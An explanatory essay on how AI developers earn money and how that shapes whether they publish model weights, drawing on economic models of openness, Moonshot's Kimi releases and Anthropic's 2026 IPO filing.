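# How AI developers make money, and how that affects whether they release model weights

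## What is sold, and what is given up when weights are published

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the program and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model or change it through further training, known as fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

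Some developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and charge people to use the model, which is then called closed. Others put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from closed models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (a Chinese startup) have published weights, and several companies now offer both kinds of model.

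Developers that publish weights give away models close to the best available. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on a composite index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka points out, closed-model labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

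### The range of release options

Models range from those that nobody outside the company can use to those that anybody can rebuild, with several steps in between. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scale, with newer examples where there are any.

| Release option | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted app | Use the model inside the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 |
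| API | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
| Fully open | Also study the training data and code, and repeat the training | Olmo 3 (Ai2, a US non-profit) |

An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software reaches the model. At any of these steps, a developer can also restrict access to approved users or expand it in stages.

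The fifth row doesn't meet the usual standard for "open source", though people often call it that. Open-source software comes with what others need to study and rebuild it, under terms that let them use it as they like. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases its analysts checked included the data recipe that the official open-source definition requires. Fully open releases do exist, mostly from outside the big companies. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Other releases are partly open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of Olmo's builders, mentions that the chipmaker Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. For a developer's revenue, though, the most important step is from the fourth row to the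 fifth, where the developer releases the weights.

### One request, before and after publication

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because Moonshot AI offered it as a closed model for about twelve days before releasing the weights. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company began selling it through its own apps and API in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It released them that day.

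Suppose that during those twelve days a software company wants the model to find a bug. Its program sends the code and a question to Moonshot's API, with a key that identifies the account. Moonshot runs the text through the weights, returns an answer and counts the tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI developers measure and price usage. The launch prices were $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, according to *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A request with 30,000 tokens of code and a 2,000-token answer therefore costs eight cents.

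Moonshot controls nearly everything in that exchange. It runs the model and sets the price. The text passes through its systems, so it can look for misuse, although its contract may limit what it can keep. It can filter or refuse requests, or close the account. If it finds a flaw, it can switch every customer to a corrected model at once. The software company may itself be a deployer, meaning it builds its own product on the model. It then has similar powers over its own users for as long as Moonshot keeps serving it.

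After 4 November the company can send the same request elsewhere. It can download the weights and run them on its own machines, in which case nobody outside sees the request or can refuse it, and the price is the cost of hardware, electricity and staff. Or it can use a hosting provider, a company that runs the downloaded model and sells the use of it. The provider then sees the traffic, sets the price and can cut the customer off, and Moonshot has no part in the transaction unless its licence gives it one. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) treats price the same way in its economic model of the choice between closed and open models. The price of a closed model is the fee to its owner, and the price of an open one is the cost of computing.

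Most customers will not run the model themselves, because the file is enormous. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, far beyond a home computer (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Moonshot AI's previous model, Kimi K3, is the same size, and a user who worked through the requirements on its download page concluded that just running it takes about eight Nvidia B300 chips at minimum. Northflank, a company that helps clients run such models, says Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving many customers. So publication seems to hurt a developer more through rival hosting providers than through customers who run the model themselves.

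The first thing a developer loses by publishing weights is the exclusive sale of the model. Licence terms can restore a little of that exclusivity. Lambert notes that the Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell hosted use of the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot above $20 million. He adds that many such conditions have never come before a court.

The developer also can't see how people use the model on other people's servers. It cannot detect a fraudster's requests there, or learn from ordinary customers' requests unless they choose to report back. Safeguards weaken too. Bengio and colleagues describe how people who hold the weights can fine-tune a model to undo its safety training, or simply delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

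A developer that publishes weights also gives up the ability to recall them, and no contract can restore it. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a model down, which stops casual users but doesn't affect copies already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. According to Lambert, Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Google could not use that right to disable a copy on a disconnected machine.

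A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has published, so uncertainty about a model's dangers or commercial value is a reason to wait. But a model that trails the leaders by three months will interest far fewer people once it trails them by a year, which is a reason to publish sooner. Publishing one model's weights does not oblige a company to publish those of its successor. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, then sold access to later models whose weights it kept private.

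### Where the money comes from

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to the model. Moonshot still sells Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and apps, along with a version that runs two to three times as fast. The company published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot told investors its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by August, up from $300 million in June. Publication evidently did not ruin the business, though the timing does not show that it helped.

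Amazon does something similar with Ergo. Customers can download the weights for free. They can also pay to use the model on Amazon's cloud service, as *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes. Amazon is previewing a mode on that service that produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard service. The faster mode runs on Amazon's own chips, which a rival host can't copy even though it can copy the weights.

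Publishing weights threatens API fees more than any other source of income. Subscriptions, such as a monthly payment for ChatGPT Plus, are probably safer, because the customer is also paying for an app. Jamison and Yu add a smaller source, the fees that companies pay to have a closed model fine-tuned on their own data. API fees and subscriptions together can be called access revenue.

Other businesses stand to gain when good models are free. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cloud companies rent out the machines that models run on, and chipmakers sell the processors in those machines. AMD, which did not help make Kimi K3, had instructions for running it on a single eight-chip server ready on release day. A company that lives on advertising or consumer products, as Meta does, can use a model to improve its apps, and may be glad if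 a rival's main product becomes cheap. Lambert lists the wish to make complements cheaper among the reasons big companies support open models.

Some income fits neither group. A developer can publish weights and charge large commercial users for a licence. It can also sell support (help with installing, adapting and maintaining a model), but so can other companies, as Northflank does for Kimi K3, which it did not build. Grants and state funding pay for most of the fully open work; the Swiss consortium, for example, trained its model on public supercomputers. Investors' money is not revenue, but it also pays for training, and a startup seeking investment may publish weights partly to get noticed.

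### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that developers that depend on revenue from selling access withhold their best weights, while those that earn their money elsewhere release them. The reasoning is that a developer that sells access would be giving away its product, while for one with other income, releasing a model costs little and may bring in business. A few years ago CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed lost revenue among the risks of open models and worried that it would discourage investment in expensive research.

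The claim concerns only a developer's best models, so it fits OpenAI, which published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed. Moonshot is a counterexample. It publishes its flagship even though it sells API use and subscriptions and has no older advertising, cloud or chip business to fall back on. The claim is therefore false as a rule without exceptions. It could still hold as a tendency, or in a narrower form in which access revenue discourages publication only where other hosts could serve the model about as well and as cheaply as its developer.

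There are at least four other explanations for why developers publish or withhold, and they overlap with the money in awkward ways.

Of the reasons to withhold weights, safety follows most directly from the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. A developer that thinks its model could help someone attack a power grid has reason to keep the weights private, whatever its income. But fear of misuse and fear of lost sales both lead a company to publish its weak models and withhold its strong ones, so this pattern does not show which fear is responsible. Better evidence would be a developer with no access revenue withholding a model as too dangerous, or a company that sells access publishing a model it judged harmless despite losing significant sales. Concern about safety does not always lead a developer to withhold weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking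 skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights.

Competitive position may matter more than the kind of revenue. The leader has customers to lose, while a company in sixth place may gain more from attention and from outsiders who build on its model. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Either rank or revenue could explain this pattern, because the companies at the top are largely the ones that depend on selling access to their models.

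Governments can encourage publication or forbid it. Four of Lambert's five examples of open-weight developers are Chinese and the fifth is Meta, so in that small group nationality predicts release at least as well as income does. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.

The cost of training is the last of the four. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs to earn the money back, so on this view every kind of developer should publish weights less often as models become more expensive. Amazon is a partial exception because it can cover the cost from its other businesses, which means the source of revenue still matters.

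No single kind of evidence can separate all of these. Economic models can show when publication would be profitable, but not whether any company reasoned that way. Company accounts can show where the money comes from, if a firm publishes them in enough detail. Prices and usage figures help show whether free weights take sales from the developer. The histories of companies that changed their policy are probably the most useful, because a company's nationality and founders stay the same while its income and rank change. Licences show which rights a developer tried to keep. Public statements are weaker evidence, since a company can give safety or freedom as its reason whatever its motive. Amazon (2026), for example, explains Ergo's open weights by its customers' wish for control. The law determines how much liability for misuse a publisher faces, and a developer's testing before release gives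 some indication of whether it takes the danger seriously enough for safety to have driven the decision.

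## What economic models predict

Companies gave software away long before there were model weights, and the usual explanation is based on complements, which are products that people tend to buy together. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there, so hotels benefit. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog Joel on Software, the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky used this example to argue that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditizing a product means bringing in so many sellers of the same thing that its price falls close to its cost.

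Spolsky explained much of the corporate money behind open-source software this way. IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and it paid for open-source software because cheaper business software increased demand for consultants. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell servers. Microsoft let every computer maker license its operating system, so competition pushed down the price of computers and more people bought the operating system.

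*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews economic research on open source from Lerner and Tirole's 2002 paper onwards. Most of that research explains companies' open-source releases as a way to attract users to something else the company sells. Jamison and Yu describe a 2025 model by Leisten that applies this idea to AI. In that model, a developer does best by releasing its weights when hosting or work for large clients is profitable enough and the free weights lead others to build applications that need those services.

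Spolsky doubted some of his own examples. He thought it more likely that Netscape's managers had gone along with their programmers, whose plan happened to suit the business. The server business that was meant to benefit did badly, and Netscape's next owner dropped it. Sun sold computers but promoted the Java language, which let programs run on anyone's computer and made Sun's own computers easier to replace. So a release may fit how a company makes money only by coincidence, and some companies publish against their own interest.

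He also noticed that software is hard to commoditize. A hard drive from one computer works in another, but a small difference between two programs is enough to keep people from switching, even when the alternative is free. If AI models are like hard drives, a free one lowers the price of all the others. If they are more like office software, a developer's rivals could keep their customers even after it publishes a model.

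### The decision as an inequality

The complement argument covers only part of what a developer gains or loses. With the other parts added, a developer that cares only about profit should publish a model's weights if:

added profit on complements + value of outside improvements > lost access revenue + expected liability

Outside improvements are the fixes, tools and training methods that other people develop using the published model and that the developer can use too. Expected liability is the probability that the developer will have to pay for harm, multiplied by the amount it would pay. Each term is measured relative to not releasing the weights.

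The two companies below are invented, and so are their numbers, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Advertiser | API seller |
|---|---|---|
| Added profit on complements | 200 | 20 |
| Value of outside improvements | 100 | 100 |
| Lost access revenue | 40 | 400 |
| Expected liability | 50 | 50 |
| Net result of publishing | +210 | −330 |

In one example, an advertiser and an API seller each decide whether to release a model's weights. The advertiser makes $20 billion a year from advertising, and better apps built on the free model would increase that by 1%, or $200 million. It would lose most of its $50 million in API revenue. The API seller would lose 40% of its $1 billion in API revenue, or $400 million, while its small support business would grow a little. Each company would also face a 1% chance of a $5 billion claim. Their different sources of revenue are the only reason the advertiser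 releases its weights and the API seller doesn't.

The API seller's result depends heavily on the assumption that publishing would lose it 40% of its access revenue. It would gain from publishing if it lost less than 7%, which could happen if other hosts were slow or expensive, or if the licence barred them from serving the model. The advertiser would do better to withhold the weights if the chance of the $5 billion claim rose above about 5%.

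These gains and losses are all smaller if somebody else has already published an equally good model. The advertiser can use that model, so it gains little by publishing its own. The API seller has already had to cut its prices, so it has less revenue to lose by publishing. The source of revenue should therefore matter most for a developer whose model is much better than the free ones.

The inequality also describes only what is best for the company, which could publish too much or too little from the public's point of view. The advertiser would still publish a model that causes $400 million of expected harm a year if it had to pay for only $50 million of that harm. Much of the $400 million that the API seller would lose by publishing is money its customers would save, so its refusal to publish could leave everyone else worse off.

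### A developer, a customer and a rival on the way

The inequality treats lost revenue as fixed, but a developer can influence it through its price. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the developer chooses its price and its openness together. The November 2026 version has three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its model, and a deployer adapts that model and builds an application on it. In the second period, an entrant arrives with a rival model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

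Openness here means everything the incumbent makes available that lowers the cost of adapting its model, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. A closed model with good documentation therefore has some openness. In the paper's main numerical example, openness ranges from 0 to 1.5.

The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the incumbent a fee, w. It also pays to adapt the model, and a better application costs more. Q stands for the application's quality, which in this set-up equals how much people use it. The deployer's adaptation costs are:

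- First period: cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)
- Second period, staying with the incumbent: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Second period, switching to the entrant: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + ηₑ)]

Here c sets the general level of cost, η₁ and η₂ are the incumbent's openness in each period, and ηₑ is the entrant's openness. When c is 1, an application of quality 2 costs 4 to build with no openness and 1.6 at the maximum openness of 1.5.

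k measures how much the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model. A team that has spent a year with one model knows how it fails and how to test it, which makes the next version cheaper to adapt. In the main version of the economic model, this knowledge doesn't help with the entrant's model. The incumbent's openness does help, because tools written for one open model often work with another, so η₁ appears in the cost of switching. Xu and colleagues mention a fine-tuning framework that supports more than 100 models.

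In the first period, the deployer improves its application until another unit of quality costs as much as it brings in. This happens at Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/2c, so a lower fee and more openness both lead to more use. In the second period nobody has a future to protect, so both developers choose maximum openness. The entrant charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it to have any chance. With those terms equal, the deployer stays if 1 + kQ₁ is at least 1 + η₁, or more simply if:

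kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The left side is what the deployer has learned about the incumbent's model, and the right side is how much the incumbent's openness has helped its rival.

Once the incumbent has decided whether to try to keep the deployer as a customer, it should be as open as that decision allows, because openness increases use and therefore income. This leaves three strategies. In Harvest, the incumbent is fully open, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it charges the high fee but limits its openness so that the deployer stays. In Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay, even though the model is quite open.

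The paper's example sets θ at 5, c at 1, the high fee at 2.5 and the low fee at 0.5. With these values, the formulas give the following profits for the incumbent over the two periods.

| Learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | **9.49** | 1.41 |

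In the middle row, the deployer under Harvest uses 3.125 units at a fee of 2.5, which earns the incumbent 7.81, and then leaves. Under Defend, the incumbent can set openness no higher than a third. The deployer uses only 1.67 units in the first period, which earns 4.17, but it learns just enough to stay (0.2 × 1.67 is a third). In the second period it uses 7.5 units at a fee of 0.5, which adds 3.75. The total is 7.92, slightly more than under Harvest.

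The best strategy changes from Harvest to Defend at a k of 0.192 and from Defend to Dominate at 0.237. As customers become harder to lose, the incumbent first becomes much less open and later opens up again. An open model could therefore come from a developer that expects to lose its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them. Price would help distinguish the two, since the developer charges a high fee under Harvest and a low one under Dominate. But Xu and colleagues warn that better models or good marketing could produce the same pattern.

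The incumbent in this example earns all its income from access, yet it chooses to be very open in two of the three rows. So even in theory, depending on access revenue need not make a developer secretive. This helps explain cases like Moonshot, which sells access but still publishes its best model.

The argument has a large gap, however, because Xu and colleagues assume that only the incumbent sells the use of its model. They leave out rival hosts and customers who run the model themselves. They treat openness as risky because it makes a different model easier to adopt. For a company that publishes weights, the more obvious risk is that somebody else sells the same model for less.

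If a rival host offers the incumbent's published model at the low fee of 0.5, the incumbent can no longer charge 2.5, so Harvest earns at most 2.81 instead of 7.81. Defend then becomes the best choice even when k is 0.1, provided that the small amount of openness it involves doesn't include the weights. Adding rival hosts therefore brings the model much closer to the simple claim that companies dependent on access revenue keep their weights private.

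The paper also includes a case in which the incumbent and the deployer merge, making the new firm resemble a company with its own products. The merged firm earns its money from users and pays itself no fee. It chooses full openness because the part of the firm that uses the model can't leave for a rival. This result gives little support to the idea that companies with other income publish their weights, because the merged firm gains from openness only by making its own adaptation cheaper. A real company could get that benefit by giving the weights to its engineers without releasing them to everyone.

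In one of the paper's extensions, the incumbent has a different reason for secrecy. If the entrant has to pay to enter the market, the incumbent can sometimes limit its openness just enough to make entry unprofitable, and then charge the high fee in both periods. In the main example, this works for entry costs between about 2.8 and 7.0.

### Why compulsory openness can backfire

Xu and colleagues test a government rule that forces the incumbent to be fully open from the start. They measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

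The rule changes nothing under Harvest, since the incumbent is already fully open. Under Defend, with k at 0.2, it raises welfare from 56.4 to 154.2 because the application becomes cheaper to build in the first period and the entrant's model becomes easier to adopt in the second.

The problem arises under Dominate. When k is 0.26, the incumbent without the rule would choose an openness of 1.41 and charge only 0.5, to build up use and keep the deployer as a customer. The rule raises openness to 1.5. Even at the low fee, the deployer's learning is now worth only 1.46, less than the 1.5 needed to keep it from leaving in the second period. Because a discount can no longer keep the deployer, the incumbent raises its fee to 2.5, and use in the first period falls from 5.4 units to 3.1.

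First-period welfare drops from 29.6 to 16.6. Second-period welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5, because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt than the incumbent's would have been. Total welfare falls from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

In this example, the rule lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range studied. The loss also disappears easily. If even a little of what the deployer learns carries over to the entrant's model (a coefficient above about 0.005, compared with roughly 0.26 for staying), the rule never lowers welfare. In a version with a slightly lower high fee, an extra running cost of 0.25 per unit is enough to turn the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain. The loss also becomes a gain throughout the range if the incumbent's openness helps its rival less than two-thirds as much as in the main version.

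Rival hosts would also remove the trap. If the rule required the incumbent to publish its weights, and another company hosted them at 0.5, the incumbent couldn't raise the price to 2.5. The same formulas then give a welfare of 168.8, higher than without the rule. They can't show whether the incumbent would have trained the model at all, because the paper takes the quality of both models as given. A developer that expected to have to publish its weights might spend less on training, which seems a more serious objection to such a rule than the trap.

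The broader point that developers respond to policy by changing their prices is more robust. Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy for using AI can backfire in a similar way. For some values of k, a small subsidy leads the incumbent to become less open and to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so customers pay more even after the subsidy.

### Definitions and penalties

Governments may also encourage openness by exempting "open-source" models from some duties, as the EU's AI Act does. This gives developers a reason to meet the definition if they can do so cheaply enough. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how the definition and the penalty for not meeting it affect what developers release.

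Their economic model has a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model (the generalist) and a company that adapts it to a particular field (the specialist). The regulator sets a threshold t on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a penalty p for any AI model below it. The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open models are exempt. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue, the generalist decides how open to make the AI model, and the specialist then decides how much to improve it.

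Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper and moves the cost of running the model from the generalist to its users. But the generalist gives up its share of the revenue and gets only a reputational benefit in return. It also has to pay to document the model and manage the risks of release, and this costs more for better models. Rearranged slightly, their condition for the generalist to meet the threshold rather than stay closed is:

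p ≥ t[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]

α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist's work and α₁ its performance afterwards. δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε the reputational benefit of openness, and c the cost of running the model, each per unit of performance. The right side is roughly what the generalist loses by opening up.

Suppose that the companies split the revenue equally, the threshold is halfway up the scale, the reputational benefit is 0.1 and the running cost is 0.01. The penalty then has to be about 0.7 before the generalist will comply if the model's initial performance is 1, and about 3.5 if it is 5. A penalty large enough to make the generalist open a weaker model may therefore be too small to make it open a stronger one.

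Qiu and colleagues find three possible outcomes. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off without increasing openness. In extreme cases, it withdraws the model. If the model is strong and the penalty is high enough, the generalist opens the model and loses money while the specialist gains. If the model is weak, both can gain. The generalist would not open a weak model without the penalty, because its share of the revenue would not cover the cost. The penalty leads the specialist to accept a smaller share, which makes opening the model worthwhile for both.

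This economic model has no separate term for income from complements, but ε could represent it. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty needed in the first example from about 0.7 to about 0.5. The same rule would then lead a developer funded by advertising to open its AI model, but not one that sells API access.

Qiu and colleagues find that better models stay closed, but this finding is less impressive because they assume that release costs rise with performance. They compare their results with real releases, and developers do tend to keep more components of higher-performing models closed. But developers worried about misuse would do the same. The economic model omits competition between several generalists and, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, harm to the public.

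### Publishing at once or selling first

So far the developer has decided about openness once, at the start, but it could also sell access for a while and publish later. Habibi models this choice. A company first looks at the best open model available and decides whether to train a better one. If it trains one, it either publishes it immediately or keeps it closed for a further period and sells API access to other software makers.

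Publishing a model's weights early lets outsiders start improving the model sooner, which helps the company's own applications, but waiting brings in money now. The choice depends on how many of the applications that could use the model belong to the company.

A company's tendency to publish its model rises and then falls as its share of applications grows. A company with few applications has little use for outside improvements, so it sells access. A company with a large share benefits from every improvement, so it publishes. A company that owned nearly all the applications would keep its model closed, because outsiders could add little to its own staff's work. AI has so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of its applications, which in Habibi's view puts them in the range where publishing can be profitable. The prediction for a company that owns nearly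 all the applications is hard to check, because no company is close to that share.

The size of a new model's lead over the free ones also matters. If the lead is small, the company gives up little by publishing the model, and an active community will soon improve it. A larger lead makes API sales more valuable, and the company may then even want to slow the open community down. Habibi suggests this could be relevant to large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases, though concern about misuse could also explain those calls.

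Habibi also looked at what companies had done and found that a model scoring 10 points higher (out of 100) than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit organizations were 14 to 18% less likely to publish than others. But among for-profit organizations, big technology companies were 20% more likely to publish than the rest, after accounting for quality.

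That last figure is about the most direct evidence available that companies with other income release more. It is only an association, and the "big technology companies" it covers behaved very differently. Meta published its main models, while Google published smaller models and kept its largest ones closed. The data also come from before 2025, so they exclude the more recent releases by Chinese startups that had no older business and gave away their best models.

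Habibi also found that researchers working on language models became more active after Meta published LLaMA, its first widely used open model. So outsiders do seem to improve open models. It is harder to say whether Meta benefited much, since its rivals could read the same research.

### Estimates from real releases

Jamison and Yu tried to measure that benefit by studying 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, such as its licence and what the developer disclosed about its data, and counted how many people built on it each month on Hugging Face.

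They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, developers still choose openness because they also learn from what others do with a model and use it to improve the next one. A hundred additional developers building on a model are associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in its successor, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. This is a large effect, since the highest score in the sample was 0.575.

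I would be wrong to take the "less than half" as a measurement of anyone's accounts, however.

Jamison and Yu chose the costs so that their model would reproduce the openness they observed, rather than taking them from company records. In the model, the long-run benefit then makes that openness profitable. If a company had published to please its government or attract staff, that would also show up as long-run benefit. The estimate of learning is also uncertain, since it is based on 62 pairs of successive models from a handful of companies.

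Jamison and Yu's results on quality are easier to interpret. Openness attracted more developers to weak models than to strong ones, and the estimated effect was negative above a quality of about 0.43. They suggest that the best models are too large for most people to run, which makes having the weights less useful. They also assume, rather than find, that openness has an extra cost for models near the frontier. Because every model in the sample was open to some degree, the study can't show why a company would keep its best model closed.

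### Predictions that could be checked

Several of these predictions can be tested. If Habibi is right, a developer will publish a model's weights when its lead over the free models shrinks and withhold them when the lead grows. A developer with a large lead will also sell a model for longer before publishing it. Moonshot doesn't fit these predictions well, because it has few applications of its own and had the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, yet it sold that model for only about twelve days before publishing the weights. This could still be consistent with the theory if Moonshot's lead over the next open model was small, or if it expected to keep most of its customers.

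A change in a company's source of income can help show whether it withholds weights for money or for safety, which a growing lead can't do. If a company that earned its money from advertising starts to sell access to its models and then stops publishing weights, while its rank stays about the same, the inequality explains the change and a general fear of misuse doesn't. Two companies with equally good models and different sources of income could be compared in a similar way, though they would probably differ in other ways too.

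Estimating the effect of rival hosts requires knowing what share of access revenue a developer loses after it publishes a model's weights. The hypothetical API seller could afford to lose 7%. A real seller might lose much more, or might gain customers who first heard of it through the free model.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure k. Teams would spend randomly assigned amounts of time working with one developer's model, then adapt either that developer's next model or a rival's to the same standard. The savings on each would show how much of their experience carries over. In the paper's example, Dominate stops being the best strategy once the coefficient for the rival's model passes about 0.018. If experience with one model mostly carried over to others, a company that relies on access revenue could, in this economic model, only be open and lose the customer or hold back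 and keep it.

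## What company accounts show

The hypothetical API seller in the last section lost $400 million a year by publishing its weights, a figure that depended on how much it had been earning from access. Company accounts show what some real developers earn from access, and which of them have other income to fall back on. Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, and Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that do, went public in 2026 and had to disclose their finances first. Most other startups' finances are known only from press reports, and the largest technology companies report income from their AI models as part of larger totals.

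### Anthropic

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a Form S-1, which includes its accounts and a list of the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to the end of September.

Anthropic first sold access to its models in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo found no advertising income in the filing and no sign that Anthropic wants any. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that customers paid $26.3 billion of that (79%) for usage and $6.9 billion (21%) for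 subscriptions. Nearly all of Anthropic's income is therefore access revenue. The usage-based share was slightly larger in 2025, at 83%, according to the Huxiu article *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (虎嗅网, 2026).

Usage fees are more exposed to rival hosts than subscriptions are, but not all usage-based revenue is API revenue. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pay for each seat, plus API rates for whatever their staff use, including in Anthropic's own apps. Some of the 79% comes from people who would have to give up a familiar product to switch.

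Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to renting $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

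The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of how the business performed. About $94 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which give investors a claim on future shares. Those claims became more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Meanwhile, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

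Computing cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, but that includes training and research as well as serving customers, so the filing doesn't show how profitable each request is. Sacra warns against inferring a gross margin (the revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) from these numbers.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Losing 40% of that, the share assumed for the hypothetical API seller, would cost it $27 billion a year, minus whatever it saved by serving fewer customers. It has no cloud or advertising business that would gain in return.

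Anthropic also has costs that won't fall if its revenue does. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that some of the computing contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use. Customers have reasons to avoid similar commitments. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," the finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, told Axios for *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

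All this gives Anthropic a strong financial reason to keep its weights private today, but it can't explain why the company kept them private in 2023, when it had only $41 million of revenue to protect. Either Anthropic was already thinking about future revenue or it had another reason, such as safety, and the accounts are consistent with both explanations.

### Large customers and cheaper rivals

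Anthropic depends heavily on a few buyers, though less than it did. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter. They were reportedly Amazon and Google, which resell Claude through their clouds, according to the Tencent News article *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026). The article also cites data from the payments company Ramp, which suggest that the top 1% of business customers account for about 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

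Large customers are also the most able to use someone else's weights. 陈 reports that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both resell Claude, at one point supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Cursor has since built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A company with a huge model bill and a staff of engineers can do this more easily than an ordinary office can, and it keeps its own customers while doing so.

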